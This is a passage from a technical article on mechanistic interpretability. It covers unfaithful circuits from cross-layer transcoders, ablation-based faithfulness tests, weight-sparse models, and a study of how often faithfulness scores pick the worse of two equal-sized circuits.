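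The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation. The per-layer transcoder suggested that the model combines memorised wording with a general preference for present-tense verbs in a list of them. Its verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls. Reducing their activity made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features.

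Among other objections, readers of the post said that the licence example may show only that the transcoder missed a particular feature. They also said that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy experiment did not test. The reply was that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ. For example, multiplying two numbers by the method taught in school gives the same answer as repeated addition. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons in steps, even if the outputs are always the same.

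*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also concedes that lookup tables may be practical only with so few inputs, and that the per-layer transcoder could be the one inventing steps in Gemma. Per-layer transcoders can invent features, as Olah (2025) found in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* by training one on a layer that computes the absolute value of each element of its input separately. One input, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the layer treats it like any other. A single memorised feature is sparser than the three general ones it replaces. Memorisation increased with the sparsity penalty and with how often the input was repeated.

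Two remedies have had some testing. For one, Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. A Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted the others, and Olah describes all the results as very preliminary.

The other remedy penalizes a cross-layer feature separately for each layer it writes to. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh may be the reason. The four-layer feature in the example would have a penalty of tanh(4) when its separate lengths are added together, which is almost 1 and still a third of the total penalty for four separate features.

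### Checks that a shortcut is likely to fail

The easiest check is to run the circuit and the intact model on the same prompts and compare the activations of the nodes they share. This is how Drori found the missing attention pattern and the nodes that changed roles. Every ablation changes some activations, so the researcher should check whether each node still distinguishes the same inputs rather than whether its values are identical.

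Checking whether the circuit includes the model's most important nodes works less well. Drori listed the 20 nodes whose removal did the most damage and found that every circuit examined lacked most of them. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost any text and seemed only to keep later activations in their normal range.

**Testing new kinds of prompt.** New samples of the same sentences would not have exposed the wrong pronoun rule. Prompts are useful when two possible mechanisms give different answers on them, as with sentences containing two names of the same gender. Researchers should also test the prediction on the intact model, as with the long nested lists. This method is limited because someone has to think of the alternative mechanism first.

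A circuit can also be used to predict the effect of altering an intermediate step. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports a circuit that names the capital of a given city's state. Small groups of its neurons encode separate steps, such as identifying the state from the city, and changing their activity changes the model's answer. A lookup table from cities directly to capitals would have no such step to alter.

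**Matching the full output distribution.** The nonsense circuit could exist only because the search scored it against chosen answers. The full model would hardly ever continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", so a search that had to match the model's own probabilities would have rejected the circuit. Chen and colleagues compared the two objectives using Edge Pruning:

| Task | What the search preserved | Average edges | Accuracy |
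|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The right answer | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | All probabilities | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | The right answer | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | All probabilities | 3,428 | 88.25% |

Circuits chosen to match the model's outputs were less accurate and 1.6 to 2 times larger. That makes them worse by the usual standard of size and task score, but they have to reproduce much more of the model's behaviour. Even a circuit that matches the model's outputs may use a different mechanism. For example, a circuit with the wrong pronoun rule could still match the model closely on sentences with one male and one female name.

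An ordinary faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so large effects from different parts can cancel out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) sets a stricter requirement. If the parts outside the circuit don't matter, ablating any combination of them, fully or partly, should leave the output nearly unchanged.

Part B in the example at the start of this section fails this test. If C and D stay while A and E are removed, the logit difference is 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, and the model favours the wrong answer. Of the 16 ways to keep or remove the other four parts, this one and one other give the wrong answer, and a third gives a tie.

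A larger model has too many combinations to try them all, so Braun and colleagues use two methods to choose which ones to test. In stochastic ablation, they choose at random how much of each supposedly unimportant part to keep. In adversarial ablation, they use gradients to look for the choice that does the most damage. Random sampling will usually expose a pair of parts that cancel each other, because half of all random choices to keep or remove each part will keep one and remove the other. But if a failure depends on the state of 20 particular parts, only about one random choice in a million will reveal it, and a gradient search is much more likely to find it.

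Braun and colleagues use these ablations to train a method that divides a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and estimates which pieces matter for each token. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying the right pieces, and that this casts doubt on subnetworks found by most other methods. The doubt is reasonable for circuits tested only by removing everything else, but nobody has shown how many published circuits would fail under adversarial ablation.

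An adversary with too much freedom can also combine small random effects to make a correct circuit fail. In a comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, someone who works on the method recommends making the adversary ablate the same parts for every prompt in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one.

The test doesn't establish completeness either. In the earlier toy model with two redundant pathways, P alone would pass, because the answer stays the same whether Q is present, absent or partly ablated.

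### What sparsity is still good for

Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method and the way it is scored, but they don't show much about whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. Later evidence suggests that it does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a far larger share of weights can be explained individually in sparse models than in dense ones. This result doesn't depend on finding a small circuit with a good task score, because the paper examines single weights instead of pruned circuits.

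Sparsity also lets researchers inspect what a circuit leaves out. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post on the OpenAI project, its main advantage is that the connections are certain to be few, with none of the small, accidental weights that link unrelated features in dense models. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, so a researcher can examine the other 32 one by one. This soon becomes harder, since the six main channels of the bracket circuit already have 283 edges.

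Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests were on the intact dense model, so they provide evidence about its mechanism that a pruned circuit's score can't.

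## Checking whether the score picks the better of two equal-sized circuits

A search for small circuits can return shortcuts, so a researcher might compare only circuits of the same size. If two runs of a search each return an IOI circuit with 963 edges, the researcher would normally keep the one with the higher faithfulness score. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues reported how often the circuit chosen this way reproduces the model's answers less well than the other.

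### Defining the worse circuit

To call one circuit worse, they needed a second measure. They used Q, the answer agreement under resampling by which they also scored the reference circuits, on 100 test prompts:

Q = share of test runs in which the circuit gives the model's answer

Each prompt gets three runs, with replacement values from three different prompts. As before, any valid year counts as correct on Greater-Than. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a 2025 paper on circuits that specify token positions, uses a similar measure of agreement and describes it as "more behaviorally grounded" than the usual ratio of scores.

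The faithfulness score F is the negative KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, averaged over 100 other prompts, so higher is better. Q misranks two circuits of equal size when the one with the higher Q has the lower F.

The candidates covered four tasks in pretrained models (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym) and ten InterpBench models, whose circuits are known from training. Geng and colleagues built one pool by removing random edges from the reference circuits and adding the same number from elsewhere in the model, changing anything from one edge to 75% of the circuit. For Acronym, they swapped attention heads instead. They built the other pool by running EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP 30 times each on all fourteen tasks. This gave 1,680 circuits, each the same size as the reference circuit for its task.

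### How often the score picks the worse circuit

These are the percentages of misranked pairs for the pretrained models. The columns show which replacement values Geng and colleagues used to calculate F. Q always uses resampling.

| Pairs compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited circuits, IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited circuits, Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited circuits, Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
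| Edited circuits, Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Search outputs, EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Search outputs, EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Search outputs, ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Search outputs, Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half of the pairs whose Q values differ. Most of the rates are well below that, but the rate for Greater-Than under zeros is at least half.

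Search outputs have higher rates under resampling than edited circuits do, probably because the search outputs are harder to tell apart. Many edited circuits barely work. IOI circuits with half their edges replaced gave the model's answer only 53% of the time on average, so almost any score will rank them below an intact circuit. The rate under resampling was 26% among IOI circuits with one edge replaced, compared with 6% for the whole IOI pool.

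For search outputs in the InterpBench models, the misranking rate under resampling was 8.7%, about half the 18.0% for the pretrained models. Ties explain part of this difference, because they count as pairs but can't be misranked. Without pairs that tie on Q, the rates are about 14% and 21%.

The rates don't show how much a wrong choice costs. For the misranked pairs in pretrained models, the loss in Q was as follows:

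| Pool | Replacement in F | Median loss | Losses of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited circuits | Resampling | 1.0 points | 12% |
| Edited circuits | Mean | 3.0 points | 38% |
| Edited circuits | Zero | 14.1 points | 65% |
| Search outputs | Resampling | 0.7 points | 4% |
| Search outputs | Mean | 1.0 points | 9% |
| Search outputs | Zero | 1.7 points | 23% |

A researcher who uses KL divergence under resampling to choose among the circuits a search returns will therefore often pick the one with the lower Q, but its Q will seldom be much lower.

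The most extreme case is Greater-Than with zero ablation, where the reference circuit had a Q of 99.7%. The 30 circuits made by replacing half of its edges had an average Q of only 56%, yet 26 of them had a higher F than the reference circuit. The reference circuit came from experiments with patched activations, so it may lack background edges that it would need under zero ablation. If so, all the circuits compared under zero ablation had lost much of the model's normal output.

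Changing the metric doesn't reliably help. Switching from KL divergence to logit difference lowered the rate for edited Greater-Than circuits under zeros from 53% to 25%, but raised the rate for IOI from 20% to 79%. Metrics can also agree on the worse circuit. Among search outputs for the pretrained models, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave a better score to the circuit with the lower Q in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

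### Whether the circuit with the higher Q is better

Q is an ablation score measured under resampling, so it reflects the mechanism only indirectly. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. The EAP-IG circuits that scored higher than the trained-in ones on InterpBench are likely examples, and anyone choosing by Q would often have rejected the known mechanism.

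Resampling isn't a neutral standard for choosing circuits either. In early experiments on sparse models, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits found with patching were "qualitatively unsatisfying" and less complete.

This matters most for the zero-ablation results. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so a circuit can be better under zero ablation and worse under resampling, and both scores can be correct. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation, some of the resampling scores would have counted as the wrong ones.

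KL divergence and answer agreement can also rank two circuits differently for good reasons. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 51% and John 49%. Circuit A gives them 49% and 51%, while circuit B gives them 99% and 1%. Only B gives the model's answer, so B does better on Q. But A's KL divergence from the model is 0.0008 and B's is 1.57. If enough prompts were like this one, the pair would count as misranked, even though A matches the model's nearly even split far more closely.

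Some of the losses could also be due to noise. If two circuits each match the model on about 98% of prompts, and their misses are unrelated, the difference between their Q values on 100 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points. The median loss for search outputs under resampling was 0.67 points, which on IOI is two answers out of 300. For circuits that match the model only half the time, the standard error is roughly 4 to 7 points, so even some of the 5-point losses could be due to chance.

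F comes from a different 100 prompts, which adds more noise. A simple baseline would be to rank the circuits by answer agreement on those 100 prompts and count how often the order changed on the test prompts. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 13% to 24% is due to a fault in the score.

### Altered inputs as the cause

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion", meaning that ablation changes the inputs to the parts it leaves in place. Two circuits can react differently to the same replacements, so one may score higher only because it tolerates them better.

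Replacement values taken from real prompts can still combine into a state the model never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a geometric argument. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Each value occurs in normal states, but the two never occur together. Grant and colleagues add that such a departure can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore it.

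Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, estimated how much of the damage from ablating one component comes from deleting information and how much comes from "spoofing", which means feeding later components something false or inconsistent. Replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least damage still deletes everything the component conveys about the prompt, so any extra damage from using zeros, averages or random activations must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as averages and 18% as much as activations from a random IOI prompt.

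Spoofing therefore accounts for most of the damage under those three methods. But replacing activations with the best constant did 89% as much damage as replacing them with activations from a matching prompt with different names. A well-matched corrupted prompt may avoid much of the spoofing, although Li and Janson warn that it can also leave useful information in place.

### Restoring the model's own signals

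To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the search experiment, some of which paired a search output with the reference. In each pair, the Q values had to differ by at least half a point, and F had to rank the worse circuit higher on both the validation and the test prompts.

They then put some of the intact model's signals back:

1. Group the edges missing from either circuit by the component that receives them.
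2. Pick some groups at random. Wherever a circuit lacks one of their edges, supply the value that edge has when the intact model reads the same prompt.
3. Check whether the better circuit now has the higher F on the validation prompts.
4. If it does, check the same selection on the test prompts.

They tried ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. At least one selection corrected the order on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked under resampling. In 60 pairs, about 5% of the groups was enough, typically one component and 17 edges.

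The 96 out of 100 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because each pair had up to 50 attempts. If a random restoration reversed the order 6% of the time, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 95% of pairs. The attempts weren't independent, and a selection also had to work on the test prompts, but the calculation shows why a control is necessary. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. The most useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs. If the search reversed those nearly as often, the repairs would show only that the rankings are easy to reverse.

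*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, which shares most of its authors with the misranking study, includes a control of this kind. The hand-found IOI circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors with the selected components added, but only 17% to 41% with random additions of the same structure.

A second problem is that the restored edges could be missing from just one of the circuits. If the worse circuit has a higher F because it contains an important edge that the better one lacks, restoring that edge gives the better circuit the missing signal and may reverse the order. The missing edge, not a distorted context, would then explain the reversal. Restoring only edges that both circuits lack would rule this out.

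The restored signals may also contain the answer. With 80% of the groups restored, much of the model is running normally around both circuits, so F no longer measures what either circuit can do alone. Geng and colleagues concede that the signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute, and they present the method as a diagnostic, not as a new score.

There is also some evidence that altered inputs often do little harm. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention put the model in an unusual state. Many interventions then produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their normal range.

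The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Liu and Chen barred the intervention from using the model's main signal for the task. Their experiments changed the model's state at one place, but a circuit test can replace thousands of edges. Their check is also unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

Altered inputs are therefore a plausible cause of misranking. The repair test shows that the order of two circuits can depend on a few replaced signals, but it doesn't show how many misrankings altered inputs cause.

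### Choosing among candidates

The large losses with zeros as the replacement value are the firmest result. A quarter of the misranked pairs of edited circuits in pretrained models lost more than 42 points, far too much to be noise. Whichever score one considers right, a ranking made with one replacement value can't be assumed to hold for another. The results under resampling support a weaker conclusion, that a small lead in faithfulness is a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another of the same size.

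A researcher with several candidates can proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the test first.** Choose the replacement values that fit the claim before looking at any scores, and use the same prompts and replacements for every candidate.
2. **Measure the noise.** Calculate the difference between two circuits prompt by prompt, with a confidence interval. Detecting a 1-point difference between circuits that match the model 98% of the time takes about 1,600 prompts if their misses are unrelated.
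3. **Report answer agreement as well as KL divergence.** *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends separate figures for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, with the number of each. GPT-2 small makes so few errors on IOI that a random set of 100 prompts has about a 41% chance of containing none. Errors have to be collected deliberately.
4. **Choose only on a clear lead.** If one circuit is ahead on both measures by more than the noise, keep it. If neither is, treat them as tied and report both. If the measures conflict, examine the prompts on which the circuits give different answers, and test their competing explanations on the intact model.
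5. **Score the winner again on new prompts.** The best of 30 candidates will usually owe part of its lead to luck.
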